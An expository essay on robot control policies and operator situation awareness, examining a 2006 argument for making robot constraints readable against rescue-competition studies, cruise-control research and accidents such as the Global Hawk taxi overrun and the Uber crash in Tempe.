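# Making robot constraints visible to operators: system knowledge, situation awareness and planning

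## Operators, constraints and the case for making constraints visible

A robot constraint is a limit on what a robot may do or a requirement it must meet, such as a top speed, a room it may not enter or a sound it must make before it moves. Engineers usually build constraints into the robot's software, and the person who runs the robot may never learn that they exist. *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*, published in 2006 by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, proposed keeping many constraints separate from the control software, in a form that operators could read and change. The group expected this to help operators understand and control their robots better, and to help other software, including other robots, make better plans by consulting the same constraints.

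An operator directs or supervises a robot in use, and a developer designs or programs it. They are often the same person in a laboratory but rarely outside it. A deployed robot, meaning one that works among people who did not build it, may have several operators at once. Fieldwork on delivery robots in *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found workers walking behind supposedly autonomous machines with smartphones and controllers, adjusting routes and speed and dealing with technical failures. Staff in the shops and restaurants acknowledged the robots' arrival alerts, entered preparation times, loaded the food and sorted out capacity problems. All of these people were operating robots, but a café worker can't be expected to solve a problem by reading the source code.

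### The robot at the doorway

Suppose a robot carrying lunch trays down a hospital corridor reaches the open doorway of a ward and stops. It shows no warning light and sends no message. The nurse responsible for the delivery has to decide what to do.

A robot may stop at the door of a ward for several reasons. A rule may bar robots from the ward while cleaners are at work, which is a constraint. The door sill may be too high for the robot's wheels to climb, which is an inability. The robot may have received a more urgent job and be waiting for a lift to another floor, in which case it is pursuing a different goal. Or a sensor may have failed, which is a fault. The nurse sees the same stationary robot in every case, but the remedies are very different. Carrying the robot over the sill helps if the sill is what stopped it. If the cleaning rule stopped it, carrying it over breaks the rule, and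 if a sensor has failed, carrying it over puts a faulty robot among patients.

*Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of cleaning robots at an airport, describes a "halting problem" in which people cannot tell whether a robot that stops near them is giving way. In one recording, a robot that had not stopped to give way started moving again just as passengers began to walk around it, and they had to hurry to get past. Those passengers could walk away, but an operator has to get the robot working again or decide that it should stay where it is.

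### Constraint, policy and control policy

Some robot control, such as keeping a legged machine upright, has to run in fast, continuous loops. Much of the rest has no such time pressure, and Johnson and colleagues gave the examples of speed limits and the distance a robot keeps from obstacles. They wrote that most robotics work up to that time put these slower constraints either into reactive behaviours (routines that link sensing directly to movement) or into the deliberative layer, the part of the software that plans. Making a setting adjustable helps only a little, because an operator who can change the speed limit may still have no way to specify a higher limit for emergencies.

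Their alternative was the policy, which they defined, following Bradshaw, as an "enforceable, well-specified constraint on the performance of a machine-executable action" by some actor in a given situation. "Enforceable" means that software can check an attempted action and block it or require something else. "Well-specified" and "machine-executable" exclude advice such as "be considerate on the ward", which no program could apply until someone had turned it into particular actions. Because a policy is tied to a situation, it can hold during cleaning and lapse afterwards. In KAoS, the software the group used to put this into practice, policies sit outside the robot's control code, where operators can read them. The ban on entering the ward is a constraint wherever it is stored, and it becomes a policy when someone writes it outside the control code in a form that people can read and software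 can enforce.

Policies are either authorizations or obligations. An authorization permits or forbids an action. For example, porters' robots may use the service lift, but delivery robots may not enter the ward during cleaning. A positive obligation requires an actor to do something, and a negative obligation waives that requirement. A hospital might require robots to announce themselves at every doorway, then waive the requirement at night.

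Johnson and colleagues gave the example of a robot that must beep before it moves. A programmer could add the beep to that robot's code, or add a switch so that an operator could turn it on and off, but either way the rule would cover only one robot and one sound. A policy could instead require all robots to give a warning before moving. It would apply to a new robot as soon as it joined the system, and a robot with lights but no loudspeaker could comply by flashing them.

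Roboticists also use the word "policy" in a different sense, to mean a complete mapping from states to actions, called a control policy. It is a function π that gives an action π(s) for every state s the robot can be in. For example, at a given position and battery charge, with an obstacle ahead, the action might be to turn left at a certain speed. An authorization only defines the set of permitted actions in each state, and a control policy complies with it if π(s) is always in that set. Many control policies can comply with the same ban on entering a ward, so the ban can apply to robots of different makes, but each robot still needs a control policy to steer it down the corridor.

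### Why a constraint is hard to recognise

A robot's outward behaviour reveals little about why it did not do something. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) lists sample questions for a kitchen assistant. When the question was "Why didn't you pick the jello box?", the object was out of reach. When the same question was asked about the peeler, nobody had configured the robot for peelers. When the question was why the bowl had not gone into the box, the grasp had failed. The person asking knows what did not happen and wants to know which kind of reason applies.

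*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) sorts the reasons a robot might not accept a command by listing five conditions that must hold before it does. The robot must know how to carry out the action and be physically able to do it. Its other goals and the timing must allow the action, the person giving the command must have a role that obliges the robot to obey, and the action must not break any norm. The conditions on knowledge and physical capacity cover inability. The paper separates what the robot can normally do from what it can do now, so a fault shows up as a gap between the two. The condition on priority and timing concerns goals, while those on role and permissibility concern constraints.

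Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated their system on Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at an edge. Told to walk forward, it answered, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." Told again, it said that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and repeated the command, and the robot walked. It had been physically able to walk throughout, but a safety rule stopped it until the promise created an exception. Permission from the right person can lift that kind of constraint, but not a physical one, such as wheels too small to cross a high sill. The robot's first answer would have misled anyone who took "cannot" to mean that it was physically unable to walk. Briggs and Scheutz presented the exchange as a proof of concept and had not yet evaluated the system with users.

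It is not always clear whether a robot is stopped by an inability, a constraint or its goals. Among the imagined cases in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), a household robot that cannot find the ingredients for a sandwich is plainly unable to make one, and a taxi robot that will not make an illegal U-turn is plainly under a constraint. But a third case, in which a cleaning robot leaves a spill because another robot is scheduled to clean that floor, could be described as a matter of goals or as a rule about who does what. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a harder case, in which a robot keeps planning and never takes a step. A safety monitor forbids slightly risky squares on its map, a mission timer penalises detours, and an energy manager discourages starting from rest. None of these forbids the journey, but together they can make standing still score slightly better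 than moving each time the robot replans, so an operator looking for a single rule that stopped the robot would not find one.

A constraint can also change how a robot does a task without stopping it. In one of the household tasks in *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots' social behaviour, the robot is not allowed to handle a glass carafe, so it pours water from a plastic jug. Someone who did not know the rule would see only an odd choice of jug. When a robot cannot complete a task, the benchmark requires it to distinguish between gaps in its knowledge, limits of its design and failed attempts, and to give only reasons that the evidence supports.

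### Knowing the machine and knowing the moment

The nurse at the doorway needs to know what is happening now. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) call this situation awareness. *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* (Endsley, 1994) defines it as three levels, each building on the one before: perceiving the relevant elements of one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future.

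At the level of perception, the nurse notices that the robot is stationary, the door is open and the trays are still aboard. At the level of comprehension, she relates these facts to her goals and understands that cleaning is under way, the robot has stopped because of the ban, and lunch is only delayed. At the level of projection, she expects the cleaners to finish in ten minutes, after which the robot will go in and a second delivery robot coming down the corridor will have to queue behind it. Endsley observed that a novice may perceive the same things as an expert but comprehend far less, and the nurse could likewise see the robot clearly without knowing why it had stopped.

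A sensible decision can still go wrong if it rests on a false picture of the situation. Endsley's example was the U.S.S. *Vincennes*, a warship whose crew shot down a commercial airliner. She concluded from the accident reports that the crew's error was in judging the aircraft hostile, not in choosing how to respond to a hostile aircraft. Similarly, a nurse who restarts the robot because she wrongly thinks it has crashed is doing the right thing for a crashed robot. Endsley also expected automation to increase the need for situation awareness, because people who no longer work with the information themselves are less likely to keep track of it and may still have to take over.

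Situation awareness differs from general knowledge of the system, which Endsley called a mental model. A person builds up this understanding of how a machine works through training and experience. Endsley used "situation model" for the person's picture of the machine's current state. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise distinguishes relatively static mental models from situation awareness, which needs constant updating. For example, a nurse's mental model might include the rule that delivery robots never enter a ward during cleaning, while her situation awareness includes the fact that cleaners are in this ward now. She needs both to understand why a robot is staying out, since seeing a mop and bucket won't help her if she has never heard of the rule. A person with a good mental model can comprehend a situation almost at once, without working through the possibilities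 one by one.

A constraint can also move from one kind of knowledge to the other. An operator can learn a fixed speed limit once, but if a supervisor can change it mid-shift, the operator has to keep track of its current value.

A robot is transparent to the extent that a person can find out what it is doing, why, within which limits, and what it will do next. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, found the word used in several incompatible ways. For an exoskeleton, it can mean that the wearer feels no resistance from the machine. Under one definition they collected, automation must be "inspectable", so that a person can readily look up its mechanisms and reasons. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, applied Endsley's levels to the displays through which people supervise autonomous machines. Such a display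 would show the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions, then its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account, and then its predicted results. Constraints therefore belong with the reasoning, as part of what an operator needs to understand why a robot has stopped.

The timing of the information also matters. The National Academies committee distinguished displays that support real-time awareness from explanations of what a system has already done. In fast-moving work, it expected such explanations mainly to improve people's mental models for the next occasion. A list of ward rules read during training and a message at the doorway therefore serve different purposes, even if the wording is identical.

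### The 2006 argument

Johnson and colleagues argued for transparency in a few paragraphs of a paper mostly about how KAoS works. Their argument can be broken into five premises.

1. **Operators of deployed robots are seldom their developers.** As robots move out of the laboratory, the person running one is unlikely to have programmed it. Operators are less familiar with its inner workings and, in the view of Johnson and colleagues, should not have to be. They want assurance that the robot will keep to their own constraints and their organisation's, however someone else has programmed it.

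2. **Constraints buried in code are hidden from operators.** When limits lie scattered through behaviours and planning routines, hardly anyone except the developer can understand them. Operators may struggle to manage even the adjustable ones, and a mixed group of robots makes the difficulty worse.

3. **Operators often lack the situation awareness that control requires.** Johnson and colleagues cited a study of human-robot interaction at a 2002 rescue competition.

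4. **Readable constraints and change notices improve that awareness.** A change notice is a message telling the operator that a constraint, a mode (a setting that alters how the robot responds to the same command) or the robot's ability to do its task has changed. In a demonstration for NASA, an astronaut asked a robot for a photograph, a policy prevented the robot from moving into position, and another policy required that the astronaut be notified of the failure.

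5. **The same disclosure lets software plan better.** Through policy disclosure, a service that programs can query, a planner can find out which policies apply. It can leave forbidden actions out of its search and avoid attempts that are bound to fail, and it can form a more accurate model of what its own robot, other robots and even people will do.

The conclusion about operators depends on the link between the third and fourth premises. Hidden constraints must be part of what operators are missing, and the policies and notices must provide that information when operators can use it. The claim about planning doesn't depend on either condition. A delivery robot that could look up the cleaning rule before leaving the kitchen could take another ward's lunches first, even if no one was watching the corridor.

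## What operators of deployed robots do not know

Johnson and colleagues cited only one source for their first three premises, *Beyond Usability Evaluation* (Yanco, Drury and Scholtz, 2004), a study of a 2002 robot rescue competition. It is relevant only to the third premise, that operators often lack situation awareness, and they offered no evidence for the other two. The operators in the study did lose track of their robots, but the teams were running their own machines, and they mostly lost track of where the robot was and what was around it, rarely of its constraints.

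An operator can therefore lack situation awareness for reasons unrelated to hidden constraints. Judging how much these constraints contribute to the problem requires specifying what the operator doesn't know.

### Five gaps

An operator may not know a robot's state, mode or limits, why it did something, or what has changed since anyone last checked. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of all five. The researchers interviewed 16 people who had worked repeatedly with robots in jobs such as search and rescue, apple picking, mine inspection and aircraft manufacture. They grouped the mishaps from these interviews by consequence, such as a delayed or missed action, but the mishaps can also be grouped by what the person didn't know.

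Operators sometimes do not know what state a robot is in. A worker who shared drilling and sanding jobs with a robot saw it standing still and thought it was broken, when it was planning its next movement. The worker then did things that the robot's program did not allow for and disrupted the process. Another operator repeatedly tried to help a robot through a narrow doorway, not realising that it had caught on part of the frame.

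Operators of a simulated search and rescue system had gaps in their knowledge of its control mode. The person could drive, the robot could drive, or they could share the work, and either could change the mode. Greater autonomy usually reduced how much an operator had to keep track of, but here it sometimes increased it, because the operator also had to notice when the robot had switched modes and decide whether the switch made sense. One interviewee said that when the two disagreed, the operator had to "fight for control" by switching back and forth.

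An operator of an inspection drone wrongly believed that its automatic fail-safes would always handle a low battery, and so was late in bringing the drone back to a safe landing spot.

Two of the apple pickers described not knowing why a robot acted as it did. One was puzzled when a robot arm took a strange path to the fruit. The planning software had calculated eight possible solutions and picked one at random. Another wanted to be able to ask a robot why it had stopped, since the cause might be excessive force in a joint, brought on by path-planning constraints that were set too tight. This second case is close to what Johnson and colleagues had in mind. A readable list of constraints could have helped with it, but would not have explained the arm's strange path, because the software chose that path at random.

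Operators' knowledge can also become outdated. One harvesting robot's worn wheels affected its braking, and the operator was slow to understand this. The robot ended up parked where its arm had too little room to reach the apples.

The gaps overlap, since a switch of mode is itself a change and often brings different limits. They are still worth distinguishing because publishing constraints does not close them all. Published constraints cover only the limits that someone has imposed as rules, so they explain an action only when a rule was behind it and reveal a change only when a rule has changed. They do not show whether a robot is planning or has broken down, so operators need a status light for that.

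### When the information was there

Many of the mishaps in the interviews resulted from inattention, overload or inexperience rather than hidden information, so publishing more constraints would not have prevented them. A drone operator was looking elsewhere when the display showed a low-battery warning. Another operator was busy with a different task and missed a pop-up request for fresh sandpaper. Two people described robots that drove themselves onto a train track or into a concrete pit while the operator spent too long attending to a different robot. Operators new to a robot that handed out craft materials were so occupied with the controls that they missed signals from the people they were serving.

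As a rough test, an error did not come from a gap in knowledge if a practised operator, in no hurry and looking straight at the display, would have made the right decision. By this test, the overlooked battery warning is not a gap in knowledge, but the robot arm's random path is, since nobody could have worked it out from watching.

Such a test is hard to run on real people. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) built a tool that records where someone looks while watching video from two robots, then replays the shifts of gaze and asks the person what caused them. They included the questions because eye tracking alone cannot establish why a person looked away. It also cannot establish whether the person understood.

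An operator also doesn't have to know everything. All 16 interviewees agreed that how much they needed to know varied during a job. One said gaps in awareness were normal, particularly when watching several robots. Nine said their interface left out information they needed, but eight complained that busy or duplicated displays made it harder to follow what was happening. Not knowing about a limit does no harm if it never affects the task, and showing that limit all the time could make a relevant one harder to notice.

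These interviews show that each kind of gap occurs among people who use robots seriously, but not how often. The examples are recollections, picked because they were memorable, and people can only recall mistakes they noticed.

### The rescue competition of 2002

Yanco, Drury and Scholtz avoided that last difficulty by observing operators at the Robot Rescue Competition of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Operators at a remote station sent robots into a mock disaster site to find mannequins representing victims. The study covered four teams' systems, and each run lasted 15 minutes. As Yanco and Drury later described in *Rescuing Interfaces*, the researchers filmed the robots and the operators' screens, and said nothing that might affect the result. They then coded every second of the video to measure how long people spent on navigation, finding victims, handling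 failures and managing the robots. They also gave a fire chief about five minutes' training and let him drive. He was the only operator in the study in the position that worried Johnson and colleagues.

One team's robot had four modes, which the operator selected with buttons on a touch screen. In teleoperation mode, the operator had full responsibility for where the robot went. In safe mode, the operator still steered, but the robot used its sensors to keep the operator from driving it into obstacles. In shared mode, the operator indicated a direction and the robot found its own way, and in autonomous mode it travelled without guidance.

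The chief was driving the robot in safe mode when it would not enter what looked like an opening. He could not see why, so he switched to teleoperation, which removed safe mode's protection, and drove the robot through a sheet of Plexiglas.

He could see that the robot had stopped, and he knew enough about the modes to change to another, but he did not know why it had stopped. Reading the rule for safe mode beforehand would not have been enough, because it is hard to see how "the robot stops for obstacles" applies to a gap that appears empty. He needed to know both that the rule had stopped the robot and that something was in the way.

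However, the incident is weaker evidence for the 2006 argument than it first appears. The team's interface included a sensor map with blocked directions filled in red, which may have shown the chief part of the answer. Someone with more than five minutes' training might have thought to look there. The incident also involved only one chief, and it is unclear how much of his mistake came from a poor explanation and how much from inexperience.

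Knowing the reason would not always have prevented a crash either. In one of the CSIRO interviews, a drone operator in a dusty place found that collision avoidance was preventing the drone from moving properly. Unlike the chief, this operator understood what the safeguard was responding to, but also switched it off. The drone then ran into an object because the operator had failed to tell it apart from the dust.

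In the competition study, a developer lost 8.5 minutes, more than half the length of a run, because he had forgotten where his camera was pointing. No other lapse in the study wasted as much time. Yanco and Drury describe what appears to be the same episode. The team had not yet finished the video window in its interface, so the picture was on a separate monitor, and the operator moved the camera by tapping a blank area of the touch screen. Nothing on the interface showed that the camera was off-centre. By the following year the team had added indicators for pan, tilt and zoom.

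He had difficulty because he did not know something about the robot's state, even though he had created that state himself. Access to the source code did not help him. Another operator in the study made an error and never noticed it, so an interview afterwards would not have revealed it.

Most of the lapses that the researchers recorded concerned the robot's location and surroundings, so the citation supports the premise that operators often lack situation awareness. Apart from the few moments that the chief spent in front of the Plexiglas, it gives almost no evidence that hidden constraints are the cause.

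### Poor awareness with little to hide

Two other studies of rescue robots show the same separation more clearly, because their operators drove the robots by remote control. The operators made the decisions, so the robots had few rules of their own for anyone to misunderstand.

In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004) reviewed video of 12 runs by the three best teams at a 2003 competition in Padua. They looked for critical incidents, which they defined as situations in which the robot could have damaged itself, a victim or the surroundings, and recorded those that turned out badly. Their text gives a total of 52, but the breakdown adds up to 53. An obstacle held up the robot in 26 incidents, 15 were problems in manoeuvring through the immediate surroundings, and 12 involved a robot in a degraded condition, such as one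 that had tipped over or had a broken sensor. They attributed every incident to the operator's poor awareness of the robot's location, activities, status or surroundings.

The fact that every incident fell into one category is less impressive because the scheme's other four were effectively ruled out. Three kinds of awareness could not apply, since each team had a single operator, the robots did not communicate with one another, and the robots had to interpret only basic driving and sensor commands. The fourth was awareness of the overall mission, which was too simple to get wrong. The scheme includes constraints only as something that robots need to know about people. If an operator had run into trouble by not knowing one of the robot's own limits, the coders would have had no separate place to record it.

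Operators often couldn't tell why a robot was stuck. They realized something was wrong when the video stayed the same while they were commanding the robot to move, or when they heard the motors revving. The operator with the fewest obstacle incidents, 6 against 9 and 11 for the other two teams, had a movable camera that could look down at the robot's front wheels. This better view of the physical situation helped him see where the wheels were relative to the obstacles and steer through very tight spaces.

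Burke (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, analysed what five robot operators said during a disaster-response exercise. Of their statements to teammates, 54% were about perceiving and understanding the situation. These covered the robot's condition and how it was situated in its surroundings (38% of all statements), the environment (13%) and the information the operators had gathered (3%). Another 21% were about navigation and 16% about search strategy. The operators turned to teammates for what they could not work out through the robot's camera, and Burke concluded that searching with a robot is a job for a team.

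The 54% is a share of statements, not a measure of how much the operators knew, and it includes both reports of what they could see and requests for help. Observers rated each operator's awareness from 1 to 5. The two operators who scored 4 or 5 talked more to their teammates than the two who scored 1. Talking may have improved their awareness, or they may have had more to say because they already understood the situation. Five people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

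These operators were having trouble with machines that made almost no decisions, so better access to constraints could have prevented few of their problems, even if every premise of the 2006 argument is true. Such access may help more with the robots that people now deploy. Zhou and colleagues describe fleets on campuses, in hospitals and in warehouses in which each robot is mostly autonomous and a person steps in when something goes wrong. The supervisor of such a fleet has less need to judge the distance between a wheel and a brick, but when a robot stops, many more software decisions could explain it.

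### Operators who did not build the machine

The premise that operators are seldom developers is the easiest of the three to accept for robots in everyday use. The café staff who loaded delivery robots, for example, had clearly not written the software. But research on situation awareness has mostly studied people who build robots or work in robotics. The competition teams operated their own entries. Of the 16 people in the CSIRO interviews, 14 worked in robotics research or engineering, and none described themselves as a novice or an advanced beginner. Senaratne and colleagues also left out restaurant delivery robots, because they wanted cases in which people and robots worked interdependently on a shared mission.

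Gaps that confuse robotics professionals are likely to confuse café workers at least as much, so these studies may understate the problem. The studies also suggest that expertise in robots does not fully prevent this confusion. Robot software now contains so much that someone who works on robots for a living can still be unable to say why an arm moved as it did. In a system with many contributors, even a developer may be unfamiliar with most of the code.

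Drivers are a better example of ordinary users, because almost none of those who use adaptive cruise control helped design it. The system holds a speed chosen by the driver and adjusts it to keep a distance from the vehicle in front, but it does not handle every situation. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, noted that users are unaware of some or all of its limits, and that many have only a rudimentary mental model of the system and trust it too much.

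One study put 26 people, some of whom already used cruise control, in a critical situation. The users' mental model of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not. This supports the 2006 argument more directly than anything from the rescue competitions, because it connects what people believe about a machine to what they do when it fails. It also suggests that telling people what the machine cannot do is more useful than warning them to trust it less. However, the sample was small, and people who had chosen to use cruise control may have differed from the others in ways besides experience.

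### What users hear at the start

An experiment can deal with that objection by giving similar people different information. Beggiato and Krems (2013) did this in *The Effects of Preliminary Information about Adaptive Cruise Control on Trust and the Mental Model of the System*. They selected 51 participants from 396 applicants, matched them across three groups, and gave each group a different description of the same kind of system. The realistic description listed all the potential failures, the idealistic one left them out, and the third was wrong. They then followed how the participants' mental models and trust developed over time.

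The idealistic group is the most relevant to robots because its members were in the same position as an operator whose robot has limits that nobody has mentioned. They had been told nothing false about failures.

*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, a thesis on the same subject, found that users' initial mental model had a lasting influence on how they learned, on their situation awareness and on their trust. It recommends that studies of trust and acceptance measure this initial model and try to control for it. But incorrect and incomplete models converged as people gained experience, so drivers who started with a bad description could still overcome it.

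That second result is an objection to publishing constraints. If people learn a machine's limits by using it, a written list might do little more than save them some early confusion. The objection is strongest for limits that come up often and stay the same. A driver can learn on a regular commute that cruise control handles a certain bend badly. But a nurse may work near a delivery robot for months without seeing it follow a rule that applies only in emergencies, and would then have to learn the rule during one. Past experience also doesn't teach operators about a rule that has just changed.

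Most of cruise control's limits are also things it cannot do, whereas the 2006 argument concerns rules that somebody has chosen. Drivers see cruise control perform badly when it reaches such a limit, but a robot that stops because of a rule still seems able to continue. Rules may therefore be harder to learn from experience, though these driving studies did not compare the two kinds of limit.

The driving research raises a different problem for the second premise, that operators don't know the constraints because of where they are stored. Owner's manuals commonly describe the limits of cruise control in plain language, yet many drivers don't know them. Taking a rule out of the code removes one obstacle to knowing it, but the operator still has to come across the rule, understand it, and recognise when it applies.

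## Accidents in which operator and machine worked to different limits

An operator and a machine can work to different limits in two ways. If the machine lacks a limit that the operator knows (a missing limit), it may do something that no operator would have allowed. The operator may also be unaware of a limit that the machine has (a hidden limit), and so may count on help that the machine will not give. Functions can be hidden in the same way.

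Making constraints readable helps directly only when the limits are hidden from the operator. An operator who already knows that an aircraft should taxi slowly gains nothing from reading the rule, because the rule is missing from the machine. The fire chief who drove a robot through Plexiglas did little harm, but investigators have studied some accidents with unmanned aircraft and automated cars closely enough to ask which kind of mismatch was involved and whether a visible constraint would have changed the outcome.

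### The aircraft that taxied at 155 knots

On 6 December 1999, a Global Hawk, an unmanned US Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, cut short a flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California because of a temperature problem in its electronics compartment. After it landed and stopped, its crew on the ground commanded it to taxi. The mission plan had set a taxi speed of 155 knots, about 178 miles an hour, and the aircraft accelerated until it was going too fast to make a turn. It ran off the runway and its nose gear collapsed.

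Johnson and colleagues wrote that the operators were "very aware of taxi speed restrictions" but that the aircraft had no information about them and blindly followed an accidental command. They argued that a policy could have provided an additional safety check.

The source they cited, Williams (2004), describes the accident differently. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, attributed the speed to a bug in the planning software and said it was "unknown to the crew". Williams did not mention what the crew knew about taxi limits, though presumably they would have known that 155 knots was too fast. The crew meant to send the taxi command but did not intend the speed it included.

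*Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) traces the number to the aircraft's descent speed, which programmers had set to 155 knots. The software used that speed between any two consecutive waypoints whose altitudes differed by more than a certain amount. The developers had not expected two taxi waypoints to differ by that much, but two did, so the software applied the descent speed to a taxi route.

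Williams called this a bug in 2004 but described the software as "performing as designed" in 2006. Press reports on the Air Force's investigation also differ. Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, reported that the accident board had blamed a software glitch, while Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reported an Air Force statement that the aircraft had received a mistaken command. All of these descriptions can be true, because the program correctly followed a rule that was wrong for taxiing.

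The accident therefore involved both kinds of mismatch. The aircraft had no limit to stop it taxiing at a dangerous speed, and the planning software had a rule whose effect the crew did not know.

Showing the crew the taxi limit would probably have changed nothing. Publishing the descent rule might have helped the people who prepared the mission plan, but only if one of them had realised that it could apply on the ground, which the developers had not. Showing the crew the speed the aircraft was about to use, as Williams recommended, would have been more useful. The aircraft was standing still, so they would have had time to read the number, and 155 knots is obviously wrong. A list of constraints would not have included that speed, though, because it was part of a command.

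The speed was in the mission plan, where someone could have found it. But a Global Hawk plan took three to five weeks to write and validate, and nobody had validated the taxi commands for the contingency the aircraft was following that day. The aircraft's status reports were also hard to use because they were coded in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation. An enforced speed limit would not have relied on anyone noticing the error, if the software could tell taxiing from taking off.

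### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and video. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

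| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification several times between unknown object and vehicle, then to bicycle; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
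| 1.2 | Predicts that a bicycle will be in the car's path, with no room to steer around it; begins a one-second delay without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Begins to steer |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

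The software detected the pedestrian early but could not predict her path. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. If the object was newly classified as a vehicle or a bicycle, the software predicted that it would either stay still or travel along its lane. The designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

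Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". The delay applied when avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the system held off braking while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber said it had added the delay because a false alarm could make the car manoeuvre violently.

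If the hazard was still there after one second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The designers had not programmed it to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said Volvo's systems were incompatible with Uber's because the radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritize competing commands.

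The NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the automated system as a factor, although the delay and the disabled brakes look like hidden limits with a fatal result. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and included exercises with motorised dummies acting as pedestrians. She had also completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The finding is about her general knowledge and does not establish that anyone had told her about the one-second delay.

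The Board concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the console. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the system, but the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash.

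The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving slowly towards the site could see a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. In the crash, the car's radar first detected the pedestrian from about 350 feet away.

### What would have changed the outcome in Tempe

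Knowing about the delay would not have helped the operator while she was looking away from the road. An alert at the start of the delay, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably not have made much difference either, because she looked up about a second before impact anyway. Earlier in the trip, she took control three seconds after an alert that the automated system was disengaging.

Removing the delay might not have saved the pedestrian. The system limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had begun braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have reached the point of collision at 30 to 35 miles an hour. The pedestrian might have had slightly longer to get clear, but the larger problem was that the software had recognised the danger so late. Uber later simulated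 the crash with newer software, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

The factory systems would have had more time to act than Uber's system did. In Volvo's simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and emergency braking began at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations on her movements and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour before hitting her in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. But leaving these systems on seems much more likely to have prevented the death than telling the operator they were off.

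Knowing the limits could still have helped earlier in the trip, if it had persuaded her to watch the road. Uber had already banned operators from using phones and could dismiss anyone who broke the rule, but it seldom checked the video from the camera facing the operator. In autumn 2017 it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB listed poor supervision among the contributing factors, along with Uber's failure to guard against automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a machine closely because it usually works. One more piece of information about the braking system probably would not have overcome these problems.

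A readable description of the delay might have been more useful to someone outside the car. Uber's group had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. An independent reviewer could have questioned a plainly written rule that the car must wait a second in an emergency and must not brake hard when a crash is unavoidable, but would have found the same rule much harder to spot in the software.

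After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed the car to brake hard to make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's safety systems on. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it had lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour.

### When control changes hands

Hidden settings contributed more clearly to several accidents in which one drone operator handed control to another. Two people flew the US Army's Hunter. An external pilot stood beside the runway and controlled take-off and landing by eye. An internal pilot at a ground station took over for the rest of the flight, setting a heading, altitude and airspeed for the autopilot to hold.

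Before one flight, a maintenance worker turned off the autopilot and forgot to turn it back on. The external pilot did not notice because he or she did not use it. The internal pilot then took control, expecting the autopilot to be working, and did not see that the aircraft was descending until it was too late. The crew had no display showing whether the autopilot was on. An indicator might well have prevented this crash, because the internal pilot was at the controls and did not know the autopilot was off.

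After one of the Army's smaller Shadow aircraft was damaged in a failed automatic landing, the crew ordered its engine to stop, but the aircraft's broken antenna did not receive the order. The ground station's software kept the order active while it waited for an acknowledgement. When the same station took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, that aircraft received the old order. Its engine stopped unexpectedly, and it crashed too.

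The crew had skipped items on the checklist for taking over the second aircraft, and their display did not clearly show that the order was still pending. A clearer display might have prompted them to cancel it. A policy that limited each command to the aircraft the crew issued it for could have prevented the crash even if nobody had looked at the display.

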